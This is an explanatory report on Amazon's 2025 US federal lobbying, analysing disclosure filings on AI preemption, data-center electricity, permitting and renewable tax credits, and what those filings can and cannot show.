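# Amazon's 2025 US federal lobbying on AI regulation, data-center energy and chip exports

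## What Amazon spent and what the disclosures can show

Amazon spent about $17.73 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025. It sells AI services, runs data centers that use a lot of electricity, and depends on advanced chips, so it had a stake in three disputes that ran through the year: whether states may regulate AI, how data centers get their power, and who may buy American AI chips. Amazon also lobbied on postal rates, drones, telehealth, and work visas, among many other issues.

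Most of the public evidence comes from reports that Amazon files under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a 1995 law that requires lobbyists and their employers to report federal lobbying to Congress. The reports are good evidence of which subjects Amazon raised and how much it spent in total, but poor evidence of how much it spent on any one subject, and they rarely show which side it took.

### How the law works

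A company that employs lobbyists must register once it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. A lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500. Someone is legally a lobbyist if they contact covered officials more than once for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) lists these thresholds and comes from the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who receive the reports.

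Every registrant then files a quarterly report, the LD-2, within 20 days of the quarter's end. Amazon.com Services LLC, the subsidiary that employs Amazon's lobbyists, files one for its own work (the in-house filing), and each outside firm it hires files another. The company enters a single sum for the whole quarter on the first page, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. The report then has one page for each general subject, labelled with a three-letter issue code such as TRD for trade. Each page lists the specific issues in a free-text field (line 16), the houses of Congress and agencies that the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names. The form has no field for spending on each subject or for the company's position on a bill.

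For line 16, the statute, as Justia reproduces it, requires a list of bill numbers and particular executive actions "to the maximum extent practicable." The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House ask for more. They consider a bill number alone inadequate because a reader should be able to learn the client's actual interest without looking anything up. Their model entry cites only the environmental restoration provisions in one title of a huge spending bill. But their guidance does not have the force of law, and Amazon's entries are much less specific than the model.

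Amazon's immigration entry used the same wording in all four quarters of 2025. Its first-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2025) still listed the Farm, Food, and National Security Act of 2024, and its second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2025) still listed the Multi-Cloud Innovation and Advancement Act of 2023. Both bills had expired when the previous Congress ended in January 2025. A bill's listing is therefore decent evidence that Amazon cared about the subject, but weaker evidence that anyone lobbied on that bill that quarter.

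The reported total depends on which of three accounting methods the filer chooses. Method A follows the LDA's definitions. Method B, for charities, and Method C, for businesses and trade associations, let filers report the lobbying figure they compute for tax purposes. That figure includes lobbying of state and local officials and appeals to the general public, which filers may not subtract. Amazon appears to use Method A. Its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* (2025) lists $17.73 million for federal lobbying and a separate $9.66 million for state and local work, which Method C would have required Amazon to include in its federal reports.

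Plenty of influence falls outside the law altogether:

- Section 1602 of the act exempts written comments that a company files on the public record of an agency proceeding. Anyone who wants Amazon's comments has to look in the agency's docket. (The work behind them does count if it also supports direct lobbying.)
- Contacts with most career civil servants do not count. In the executive branch the law covers the President and Vice President, the President's executive office, the top ranks of appointees, the lower political appointees known as Schedule C, and generals and admirals.
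- Under Method A, a company can leave out what it pays for advertising that urges citizens to contact their representatives.
- Communications that a subpoena or a federal contract requires are exempt too. For a company that sells cloud services to the government, that could cover a lot of conversation.

Outside checks on the reports are light. The Government Accountability Office's yearly audit for Congress, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), tested a random sample of 101 quarterly reports, none of them Amazon's. Filers produced documents supporting the dollar amounts for an estimated 94 percent of reports and all the relevant issue codes for 87 percent. These results are better evidence of sound bookkeeping than of complete disclosure, since the auditors did not have to determine whether the reports captured all the lobbying that took place. Filers have no legal duty to keep supporting records,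 and the federal prosecutors who enforce the Lobbying Disclosure Act reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist under it in 2025.

### The 2025 total

The amounts in Amazon's four in-house lobbying reports for 2025 add up exactly to the annual figure in the company's statement. Quiver Quantitative, a data site that republishes lobbying disclosures, posted several of the quarterly amounts as they came out, and Amazon's *Lobbying Report* (2026) gives the fourth-quarter amount.

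| Quarter | In-house total | Change on previous quarter | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $4.33 million | | Amazon's annual total less the other three quarters |
| Q2 2025 | $4.46 million | +3.0% | Quiver Quantitative |
| Q3 2025 | $4.35 million | −2.5% | Quiver Quantitative |
| Q4 2025 | $4.59 million | +5.5% | Amazon |
| **2025** | **$17.73 million** | | *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* |
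| Q1 2026 | $4.38 million | −4.6% | Quiver Quantitative |

Amazon spent $17.87 million in 2024, according to a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren from Huseman (2025), the company's vice president for public policy. Spending fell by $140,000, or 0.8 percent, in 2025. Rounding cannot explain the fall, because it can shift a year's total by at most $20,000 either way. Still, Amazon's federal lobbying spending barely changed in a year when Congress fought over AI rules and chip exports. The company may have moved people and money to those issues from others, since the total would not show such a shift. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $50,000 more than in the same quarter of 2025, another small change.

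Other tallies differ slightly. One report citing Bloomberg puts Amazon's 2025 spending at $17.89 million, $160,000 more than Amazon's own figure. About three outside-firm reports would be enough to explain the difference, but so could an amended filing. Compared with Amazon's figure for 2024, the higher number gives a rise of 0.1 percent instead of a small fall. Neither change is a trend, and whether Amazon appears to have raised or cut its lobbying spending in 2025 depends on the database.

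Rankings of Amazon against Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia are sound only if every figure is an in-house total for the same year under the same accounting method. If Amazon switched to Method C and added the state and local spending in its statement, its total would rise to roughly $27.4 million, about 54 percent more, even if it did no more federal lobbying.

### Outside firms and double counting

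Amazon also hires lobbying firms, whose reports are public. Origin Advocacy (2025), a firm in Arlington, Virginia, reported $50,000 of income from Amazon for the first quarter of 2025. It used three issue codes, and its entries are much less detailed than Amazon's own. The full trade entry is "Issues related to US trade policy," which could mean tariffs, customs paperwork or chip exports.

The firm's report is more useful for identifying lobbyists. Of its two, Sean McLean was once legislative director to Senator Ted Cruz, and Halie Craig had been policy director of the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired in 2025. Amazon's in-house filings do not name outside lobbyists, so a reader who checks only those would miss both.

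Adding Origin Advocacy's $50,000 fee to Amazon's $4.33 million for the quarter would very likely count the same money twice. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House tell companies to include everything they pay to outside lobbying firms in their own totals, whether or not those firms also file reports. If Amazon followed this rule, the $4.33 million already includes the fee.

Databases can make an outside firm's filing look like Amazon's own. Quiver Quantitative announced $60,000 of "AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC lobbying" on satellite issues for the third quarter of 2025, in the same format it used for the $4.35 million in-house report. The smaller sum almost certainly comes from an outside firm that named Amazon as its client. Searching for only one client name can also miss filings, because Origin Advocacy's client is "Amazon.com," while U.S. Senate records list the client of another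 firm, Jeffries Strategies, as "Amazon.com Services LLC."

### Why the total cannot be split by subject

Amazon used 22 issue codes in each of the first, second and fourth quarters of 2025. The table gives a much shorter version of each entry in the first-quarter *Lobbying Report*, along with the number of in-house lobbyists Amazon named under each code.

| Code | General subject | Lobbyists named | Some of what Amazon entered |
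|---|---|---|---|
| TEC | Telecommunications | 10 | Broadband, satellites, content moderation |
| CPT | Copyright, patents, trademarks | 14 | Counterfeits, music licensing, patents, AI |
| TAX | Taxation | 18 | Corporate tax, renewable energy credits |
| CSP | Consumer issues and products | 14 | Privacy, stolen goods, AI safety and research |
| HOM | Homeland security | 7 | Cybersecurity, AI |
| POS | Postal | 3 | Postal rates and service |
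| CPI | Computer industry | 10 | Cloud security, government procurement |
| IMM | Immigration | 3 | Work visas, green cards |
| TRD | Trade | 21 | Tariffs, customs, export controls |
| DEF | Defense | 14 | Procurement, space policy |
| INT | Intelligence | 7 | IT systems, cloud computing |
| AVI | Aviation | 8 | Drones, air cargo |
| FIN | Financial institutions | 8 | Payments, lending, open banking |
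| TRA | Transportation | 5 | Autonomous vehicles, freight |
| WEL | Welfare | 5 | Buying groceries online with food benefits |
| SMB | Small business | 18 | E-commerce for small firms |
| LBR | Labor, antitrust, workplace | 22 | Pay, workplace safety, competition |
| EDU | Education | 6 | Computer science, job training |
| GOV | Government issues | 8 | IT modernization, AI risk management |
| BUD | Budget and appropriations | 7 | Cloud computing in the federal budget |
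| HCR | Health | 8 | Telehealth, Medicare |
| CAW | Clean air and water | 5 | Amazon's Climate Pledge, data center energy |

The form attaches no money to these codes, so some people estimate the spending on each by dividing the total evenly among them, which would give about $806,000 per code for 2025. Congress.wiki's *Amazon.com Services LLC* page, for example, ranks the company's issues with each filing's amount "apportioned evenly across issues."

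The shortcut of dividing spending equally among issue codes is unreliable, because an equally defensible rule gives very different results. For the first quarter, equal division assigns about $197,000 to every code, so postal rates get as much as world trade. The same $4.33 million can instead be divided by lobbyist entries. Amazon named 32 lobbyists that quarter, most of them under several codes, which makes 221 entries worth about $19,600 each. Under this rule, trade gets $411,000, about twice as much as before, and the code that includes data center energy gets $98,000, about half as much.

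The headcount is not a good measure either. Huseman appears under 20 of the 22 codes, and nobody outside the company knows how he divided his time. Between the first and fourth quarters, the number of lobbyists listed under trade fell from 21 to 17 while Amazon's total lobbying spending rose by 6 percent. That total also covers outside firms, office overhead, and the time of researchers and executives who help with lobbying but don't meet the legal definition of a lobbyist, none of which a list of lobbyists reflects.

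A bigger problem is that the codes do not match the topics people ask about. In the first quarter, AI appeared under four codes, always alongside other matters such as counterfeit goods or payments security. Export controls are one item in a trade entry that also covers tariffs, sanctions and country-of-origin labels. The agency lists do not help much either. Under trade, Amazon named both houses of Congress and ten agencies, including the National Security Council, without indicating which agency it lobbied on which item.

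The number of codes also depends partly on filing habit. Amazon listed cloud computing and IT modernization under several codes. If it had merged two of those into others, leaving 20 codes instead of 22, the even split would have raised the "spending" on every remaining subject by 10 percent.

Any dollar figure for Amazon's 2025 lobbying on AI, energy or chips is therefore a guess, unless it comes from the company's internal records. The upper bound for each is the whole $17.73 million, which is too high to be very informative.

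### The groups Amazon pays

Amazon also supports organizations that lobby for their members, which it calls indirect lobbying. Its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists every US trade association, coalition, nonprofit and social welfare group that received $10,000 or more through Amazon's Public Policy Office during the year. Huseman describes this disclosure as voluntary. The groups relevant to the three disputes include the AI Infrastructure Coalition, AI Progress, Inc., the Data Center Coalition and the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities.

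The list gives no amounts, so a group that got $10,000 looks the same as one that got $1 million. Elsewhere in the same annex, Amazon itemizes its gifts to state politicians down to $250, so leaving out these amounts was a choice. The list's stated scope also excludes payments from other parts of the company.

A group's presence on the list also does not show that Amazon shares its positions. Amazon paid both the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and Americans for Tax Reform, a conservative anti-tax group, and says it may not agree with everything its recipients advocate.

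The $17.73 million already includes some of Amazon's association dues. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House require a company to ask each association what share of the company's dues goes to lobbying, and to report that share as its own expense. The association reports its lobbying under its own name, with itself as the client. So when the Data Center Coalition lobbies on a bill, Amazon's total should include its share of the cost, but the bill may appear only in the coalition's filing.

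## Federal AI rules and the attempt to override state laws

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so most of the rules come from the states. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that more than 100 AI bills became law across 38 states in 2025, on subjects such as deepfakes, automated hiring and data privacy. Many technology companies wanted Congress to override, or preempt, such laws. Republican leaders tried and failed to do so twice in 2025, first through H.R. 1, the year's big budget bill, and then through the FY26 NDAA, the annual defense bill.

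Amazon had argued publicly for federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, and a trade group it funds lobbied for the first attempt to override state laws. Yet Amazon's in-house lobbying filings for 2025 never used the word "preemption" or "moratorium".

### AI in the 2025 filings

Amazon mentioned AI under four issue codes in the first quarter. It revised several of those entries in the second quarter and made few changes to them after that, judging by the third-quarter text that Quiver Quantitative republished and Amazon's fourth-quarter report.

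| Code | First quarter | Rest of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CSP (consumer issues) | "artificial intelligence safety and research and development," with the CREATE AI Act | No change |
| HOM (homeland security) | AI, at the end of a list of cybersecurity topics | Adds the FY26 NDAA |
| CPI (computer industry) | Nothing on AI | Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act |
| GOV (government issues) | Three entries on how agencies buy AI and manage its risks | One of the three remains |
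| CPT (copyright and patents) | "copyright reform and artificial intelligence" | NO FAKES Act instead |

Amazon named only one bill alongside AI safety, the CREATE AI Act, which is mainly about research. It would permanently establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for university researchers and others who cannot afford their own. Cloud companies can supply the computing power, and Amazon has contributed to the pilot.

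The Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act would push the Pentagon to buy cloud services and AI models competitively, and would limit what large suppliers can do with the government's data. Amazon is one of four companies on the Pentagon's main cloud contract. The bill could constrain Amazon as a big supplier or help it take work from Microsoft, so the listing does not show whether Amazon supported or opposed it.

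Under the issue code GOV, Amazon reported lobbying all year on "implementation" of the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023. The bill, which never became law, would have required agencies to follow federal guidelines on AI risk, which would have affected anyone selling AI to them. The law number Amazon gives, P.L. 117-263, belongs to a defense act from December 2022, before the bill existed. That act does contain AI provisions for agencies, so Amazon may have mixed up the two. The text that Quiver Quantitative republished for the first quarter of 2026 still contains the mistake.

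The NO FAKES Act would give people control over digital copies of their voice and likeness, and would make online services liable for some unauthorized copies. The bill matters to Amazon because the company streams music and video and sells AI tools. It would also preempt some state laws, but only those on digital replicas.

Some of the wording was left over from 2023 and 2024. In the first quarter Amazon still listed the risk management bill under its old Senate number, along with the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have made agencies assess the risks of AI before buying it. Both had expired with the previous Congress, and Amazon dropped these two listings in the second quarter. Most of the entries, old and new, concern AI that the government buys or pays for, and none mentions state regulation of AI in general.

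Outside firms' reports are a poor place to look for the two missing words because their entries can be very short. PhronesisDC (2026), a firm in Alexandria, Virginia, reported $60,000 from Amazon for the first quarter of 2026 and described the work as "Issues related to corporate taxation." A firm that lobbied on an unrelated provision in a tax bill could give much the same description.

### What Amazon asked for in public

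A year before the fight in Congress, Amazon's *Advancing US regulatory leadership for AI in 2024* called for a federal approach "to avoid a patchwork of state regulations," and pointed to the hundreds of AI bills in statehouses that year. Amazon still wanted rules, and called for "robust and consistent policies throughout the country." David Zapolsky, its general counsel and head of public policy, argued for rules aimed at harmful uses of AI, according to TechTarget's *Amazon weighs in on AI regulation*.

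In early 2025 the White House asked the public what to put in its AI Action Plan. Amazon submitted a written comment, which it did not have to report as lobbying. The comment asked for energy infrastructure, access to cloud computing and chips, and workforce training, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. PYMNTS also listed consistency among state laws as a theme that the submissions shared, but that is weak evidence that Amazon itself requested it. TechTarget quotes Google's explicit call for federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules."

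### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed its version of H.R. 1 in May 2025 with a clause barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress* describes exceptions for state laws that removed legal obstacles to AI or sped up permits and procurement. States could also keep laws that put no substantive requirement on the design, performance, data handling or liability of AI systems. The clause set no federal rules to replace the state ones, so it was a poor match for the "robust" federal policy Amazon had asked for in 2024.

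On June 18 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that lobbyists for large technology companies were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Two summaries of the report differ on who did the lobbying. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* attributes it to the companies' lobbyists and describes an effort by "the likes of Amazon and Google." AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI* attributes it to INCOMPAS, a trade association, acting for members including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. None of the four companies would comment. Chip Pickering, a former congressman who runs INCOMPAS, defended the ban as "the right policy at the right time."

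The difference matters because Amazon must report its own lobbyists' contacts with senators, while INCOMPAS reports its lobbying under its own name. Both summaries rest on the same newspaper story, so they are not independent evidence. INCOMPAS's lobbying is well established because its chief executive spoke openly about it, but the evidence that Amazon's employees also lobbied for the ban is much weaker.

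Amazon's second-quarter filing is some evidence that the company did not lobby directly for the moratorium, but it does not settle the question. The filing lists H.R. 1 once, under TAX, by its formal title and with no section or topic. Amazon had plenty of tax reasons to follow the bill, including its treatment of research costs and energy credits. If its lobbyists had also pushed for the moratorium, they would naturally have listed the bill on the CSP page, beside AI safety, because the form instructs filers to use as many codes as they need. The bill does not appear on that page.

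But it is not strong evidence. Amazon named 19 lobbyists under the TAX issue code that quarter, and ten of them also appear under CSP, so many of the people working on H.R. 1 also worked on AI. An entry that names a whole bill could cover a conversation about any part of it. A filer could also decide that "artificial intelligence safety" was broad enough to include the moratorium. Amazon signed the report on July 22, after the moratorium had already failed.

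The Senate Commerce Committee under Ted Cruz had rewritten the clause to use federal broadband money as leverage over the states. Earlier that year, Amazon was paying Origin Advocacy, whose two lobbyists had worked for Cruz or his committee. This is evidence of access to Cruz's office, but not of what anyone discussed there.

A handful of Republican lawmakers also opposed the ban, deriding it as a giveaway to the biggest technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the tax bill.

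### How far a trade group speaks for Amazon

In its *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement*, Amazon says it may not agree with everything its funded groups advocate. It also acknowledges that many of them "engage in indirect lobbying on behalf of the Company," and that it expects its support to advance aims "aligned with our interests." These passages are hard to reconcile, but both can be true, so whether a group's lobbying reflects Amazon's position has to be judged separately for each group.

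The evidence linking Amazon to lobbying for the moratorium is strongest for INCOMPAS. Amazon funded the group in 2025, press reports named Amazon among the members it was lobbying for, and the moratorium would have removed the patchwork of state laws Amazon had complained about. Amazon also passed up a chance to distance itself. It seems that Amazon helped pay for the lobbying and probably welcomed the aim of curbing state AI laws, but the evidence does not establish that it wanted a ten-year ban with nothing to replace those laws.

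The link to preemption is much weaker for AI Progress, Inc. In its comment on the AI Action Plan, AI Progress (2025) described itself as a coalition that emphasizes existing copyright law. Amazon listed "copyright reform and artificial intelligence" among its own lobbying issues that same quarter, so copyright is a more likely reason for the payment than preemption. Amazon also listed the AI Infrastructure Coalition as a group it paid, but the listing doesn't show what the payment was for.

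TechNet and NetChoice have much wider agendas. TechNet (2025) represents technology executives "at the federal and 50-state level," and its members include both companies that build AI and companies that only use it. Hedger (2025), in *Comment for the Record*, describes NetChoice's mission as making the internet safe for free enterprise and free expression. A company can join groups like these for their work on taxes or privacy and have little say over their position on AI.

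Amazon's list of groups it funds also includes the National Conference of State Legislatures, which opposed the moratorium. The conference represents the state lawmakers whose AI laws the moratorium would have frozen. Amazon funded groups on both sides of the issue, so a group's position is not necessarily Amazon's.

### One standard or fifty

The main argument for a single national standard is the cost of complying with different state laws. A company usually sells the same AI model in every state. If the rules differ, it has to meet the strictest ones everywhere, maintain several versions, or stay out of some states. Large companies can pay lawyers to handle compliance, but a startup may not be able to. Pickering added that divergent state rules would hurt the United States in its race with China.

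Supporters of state AI laws doubt that the laws harm innovation. Weinberg writes in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* that he has seen no systematic evidence of them materially slowing it. He also argues that AI moves too fast for any one regulator, and that several legislatures working in parallel will cover more ground than Congress alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument," although his company would have benefited from fewer state rules.

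Weinberg's point about evidence is fair but limited, because many of these laws are very new. Colorado passed one of the broadest in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect, so nobody could measure what it cost.

Much of the disagreement is about what Congress would put in place of the state laws. A strong federal standard would address the objections of many of the states' supporters, though not Weinberg's, who wants several regulators on principle. Under a moratorium with no federal standard, the states would have to trust Congress to act later, and Congress had not acted by late 2026.

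### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which had also attracted a proposal on chip exports. President Trump publicly backed the idea. The leaders dropped the plan in early December after objections from both parties, and the bill became law later that month without the preemption provision.

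Amazon's filings come closest to the subject of preemption under the homeland security code (HOM), where they list the defense bill in the same sentence as artificial intelligence. But Amazon first listed the bill there in the second quarter, months before anyone in the leadership proposed using it for preemption. The sentence also covers payments security, cloud security and government procurement, which are ordinary reasons for a cloud company to follow a defense bill.

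The attempt took place in the fourth quarter, but Amazon's entry for that quarter doesn't show what, if anything, its lobbyists told Congress about the bill in October and November, on preemption or any other subject. Amazon had changed the wording to "implementation of" the enacted law, a phrase it used under five codes. That phrase can only describe lobbying in the last two weeks of December, after the bill became law.

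Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

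A company would have to report lobbying the White House or senior Justice Department officials on such an order. Amazon named the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission next to AI safety on its fourth-quarter CSP page. But it had also named both in the first quarter, so the listing doesn't show whether Amazon lobbied on the order.

### Where preemption stands in late 2026

In 2026 the administration kept trying to override state AI laws. In March the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC disputes the agency's power to do this. Neither document is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast points out, and the executive order isn't one either.

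The serious legislative effort is bipartisan. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also sponsored the CREATE AI Act, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft. It would have required large developers to undergo safety audits twice a year and barred states from passing new AI regulations for three years. The head of the Information Technology Industry Council, another group Amazon funded in 2025, praised the draft and said he looked forward to advancing "preemptive federal AI legislation," Shaw reported. A lawyer at the watchdog group Public Citizen objected that the draft "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms." A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

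The pair's bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set terms for their own purchases. State law would therefore continue to apply to much of Amazon's business, because the company uses AI throughout its stores and warehouses as well as developing models.

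Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and Trahan wants to go further in the states' favor. In her November summary of the bill, she calls for "floor preemption," under which a state law stays in force if it protects people more than the federal one does. A company that sells in every state would have to meet a national minimum as well as any stricter state laws.

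## Electricity, permitting and the grid for data centers

Amazon needed several things from Washington to power its data centers in 2025: faster environmental reviews, quicker grid connections, more nuclear and other carbon-free power, and tax credits that make renewable power cheaper. Its lobbying filings cover most of these briefly. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and handled some of the most important disputes, does not appear in them.

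### How the energy entry changed

For the first three quarters of 2025, Amazon reported lobbying on "data center energy" under CAW, the issue code for clean air and water. It listed the phrase among topics tied to the Climate Pledge, its promise to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040. In the fourth quarter, Amazon moved the entry to ENV, the environment code, and rewrote it.

| | Q1 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
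|---|---|---|---|
| Code | CAW | CAW | ENV |
| Energy topics | Renewable electricity data, low-carbon research | Data center energy, renewable electricity data | Carbon-free energy development, grid modernization, energy and grid reliability |
| Transport topics | Alternative fuel vehicles, vehicle charging, federal fleet, shipping, aviation fuel | Alternative fuel vehicles | None |
| Bills and laws | 2021 infrastructure law | 2021 infrastructure law, interior and environment spending bill | SPEED Act, energy and water spending bill |
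| Agencies | Energy, EPA, Transportation, State | Energy, EPA, Interior, Transportation, Agriculture | Energy, EPA, Interior |
| In-house lobbyists | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Amazon added the phrase "data center energy" to its lobbying reports between the first and fourth quarters of 2024. *A "Later-Gram"* (2025), a blog post, reproduces the fourth-quarter text, which listed nine Climate Pledge topics, including sustainable aviation fuel and plastics. Amazon's next report, its first under the new Trump administration, kept only three of them. The company had therefore cut most of its green transport topics well before it removed the last one in its fourth-quarter 2025 rewrite.

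The rewrite added no new agencies. Amazon kept the same five lobbyists on the subject and added two, Olivia Igbokwe and Jaime Hjort. Both already worked on many of its other issues, so the increase is weak evidence of a bigger effort.

Other filers use ENG, the code for energy and nuclear power, for data center electricity. Amazon did not use it in the first, second or fourth quarter, and its third-quarter energy text was the same as the second quarter's. A search for Amazon's filings under ENG would therefore miss its energy lobbying, and a search for "data center" in the fourth-quarter in-house filing would find nothing.

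*Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress* (Larreal, Dayak and Lozada, 2026) reported that Amazon's fourth-quarter disclosures covered "data centers," "grid modernization" and "energy production." Amazon's in-house filing contains only "grid modernization." The other two phrases may come from an outside firm's report for Amazon.

A change of wording can show when Amazon decided to name a subject, but not when it began lobbying on it. In *Five ways Amazon is preparing for the energy demands of the future*, an article online by August 2024, Amazon said its teams were already working with federal and state officials to modernize the grid and "remove permitting obstacles," more than a year before either topic appeared in its energy entry. Amazon may also have kept lobbying on "data center energy" after dropping the phrase, because grid reliability could cover the same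 conversations. The new wording suited an administration that talked much more about reliable power than about climate, so Amazon may have changed how it described its lobbying more than the lobbying itself.

### Faster environmental review

The SPEED Act is the most specific item in the new entry. It was moving through the House that quarter, unlike some bills in Amazon's filings that had already expired, so its listing is fairly good evidence that Amazon actually lobbied on it.

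The bill (H.R. 4776) would amend the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1970 law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. A data center on private land often needs no such study, but a power line across federal land or a new nuclear reactor usually does. The bill would narrow the effects that agencies have to consider, cut the deadline for filing a lawsuit from up to six years to 150 days, and make it harder for courts to block a project over a flawed review.

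Supporters of the bill argue that reviews and lawsuits delay the power lines and plants the country needs. Environmental groups reply that it would let agencies overlook serious harm and leave communities little time to challenge them.

Amazon did not say whether it supported or opposed the bill. It probably supported the general aim, since it had complained about permitting obstacles. But a late change in the House protected the administration's power to act against some offshore wind projects, and the American Clean Power Association, which represents renewable energy companies, withdrew its support. Because Amazon buys so much wind power, it could have wanted quicker permits and still disliked the final text.

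The House passed the bill on December 18, 2025, by 221 votes to 196. Four days later the administration halted work on five offshore wind projects, and the Senate Democrats leading permitting talks broke them off. Amazon listed the bill again in the first quarter of 2026, according to the text republished by Quiver Quantitative.

Amazon's filings list two different bills called the SPEED Act. The one listed under defense in the second quarter (H.R. 3838) covers Pentagon purchasing. Anyone searching by name could wrongly conclude that Amazon was lobbying on environmental permits months earlier than its filings show.

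### Tax credits for renewable power

H.R. 1, the budget law that briefly included the AI moratorium, also cut federal support for wind and solar. A developer can claim a tax credit for building a plant or for the electricity it produces. Amazon usually buys the electricity under a long-term contract, so it benefits when the credit lets the developer charge less.

The House version would have denied the credits to most projects that did not start construction within 60 days of the law's enactment. The final law was less abrupt:

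- Wind and solar projects that start construction by July 4, 2026 can still qualify under the older timetable. Those that start later must be running by the end of 2027.
- Nuclear, geothermal and battery projects can get the full credit if they start construction by the end of 2033, after which it shrinks.
- New limits on ties to China and certain other countries apply to both groups.

These terms gave Amazon a reason to sign wind and solar deals quickly and made nuclear power relatively more attractive.

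Amazon listed "renewable energy tax credits" under the TAX issue code in every quarter of 2025 and added H.R. 1 in the second quarter. Three of the five lobbyists on that quarter's energy page are also listed under TAX. Amazon's entry does not show whether they wanted to keep the credits, although the form has room for that information. Another client's entry, reproduced in congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing* (2025), includes "preservation of the tech-neutral energy investment tax credit."

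Amazon had a strong commercial reason to want the same. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) reports that the company had agreements for more than 40 gigawatts of existing and planned clean energy, about a quarter of the large-scale clean capacity it linked to the biggest cloud companies. LobbyMap's *Amazon in Climate Change*, an assessment of corporate climate lobbying, rates Amazon's positions as broadly positive and finds it most active on renewable energy. Neither source gives Amazon's position on the credits in H.R. 1.

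Trade groups were more open about their positions. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, asked Senate leaders to soften the House's restrictions. The Clean Energy Buyers Association, which represents corporate buyers including Amazon, opposed repealing the credits. It commissioned a study from the consultancy NERA, which estimated that full repeal would raise household electricity prices by almost 7 percent in 2026. Congress passed less than full repeal, so the estimate does not measure the effect of H.R. 1 on prices.

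### The Susquehanna dispute

In 2024 Amazon paid Talen Energy $650 million for a data center campus next to Susquehanna, a nuclear plant that Talen runs in Pennsylvania. Amazon's *Carbon-free energy* page describes the campus as "directly powered by nuclear energy." Under the original plan, much of the electricity would go from the plant to the data center without crossing the public grid, so Amazon could avoid many of the charges for using it.

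Two utility companies, American Electric Power and Exelon, objected that the campus would still rely on the grid for backup and stability, and that other customers could pay up to $140 million a year in costs that Amazon avoided. Talen replied that there should be no transmission charge for power that never used the transmission system.

In November 2024, FERC voted two to one to reject a change that would have raised the direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts, and in April 2025 it refused to reconsider. Sustainable Tech Partner, a trade site, reported the rejection and Amazon's decision to stick with the project.

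Two months after the April ruling, Amazon and Talen announced a different arrangement. Talen would supply Amazon with up to 1,920 megawatts of nuclear power through 2042, four times the amount FERC had refused to let it supply directly. Talen would deliver the power over the grid, with transmission charges.

### Connecting very large loads

In February 2025 FERC opened a broader case on the rules for data centers built beside power plants in PJM, the grid region that runs from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago and includes Susquehanna. In December it found PJM's rules inadequate and ordered new ones, including options for customers that need less from the grid.

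In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider national rules for connecting any new load above 20 megawatts to the transmission system. Under his proposal, large customers would pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they require, and those that agreed to cut their use when power is scarce could connect sooner. A single set of rules could save a lot of time for a company building in many states. But the states have traditionally overseen most such connections, and many state regulators saw the proposal as a federal takeover of their job.

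Amazon's first-, second- and fourth-quarter filings do not list FERC or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, among the agencies it lobbied. The closest item they list is the energy and water spending bill, which funds both agencies. Amazon may still have taken part in these cases, since comments on the public record do not count as lobbying. A 2024 Amazon article mentions contact with "energy regulators."

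### Who pays

The dispute over electricity bills has two parts. Utilities build power lines and substations for data centers and may spread some of the cost across all their customers. Data centers also increase demand, which can raise the wholesale price of electricity for everyone in a region, even if the data centers pay for all the lines and substations they use.

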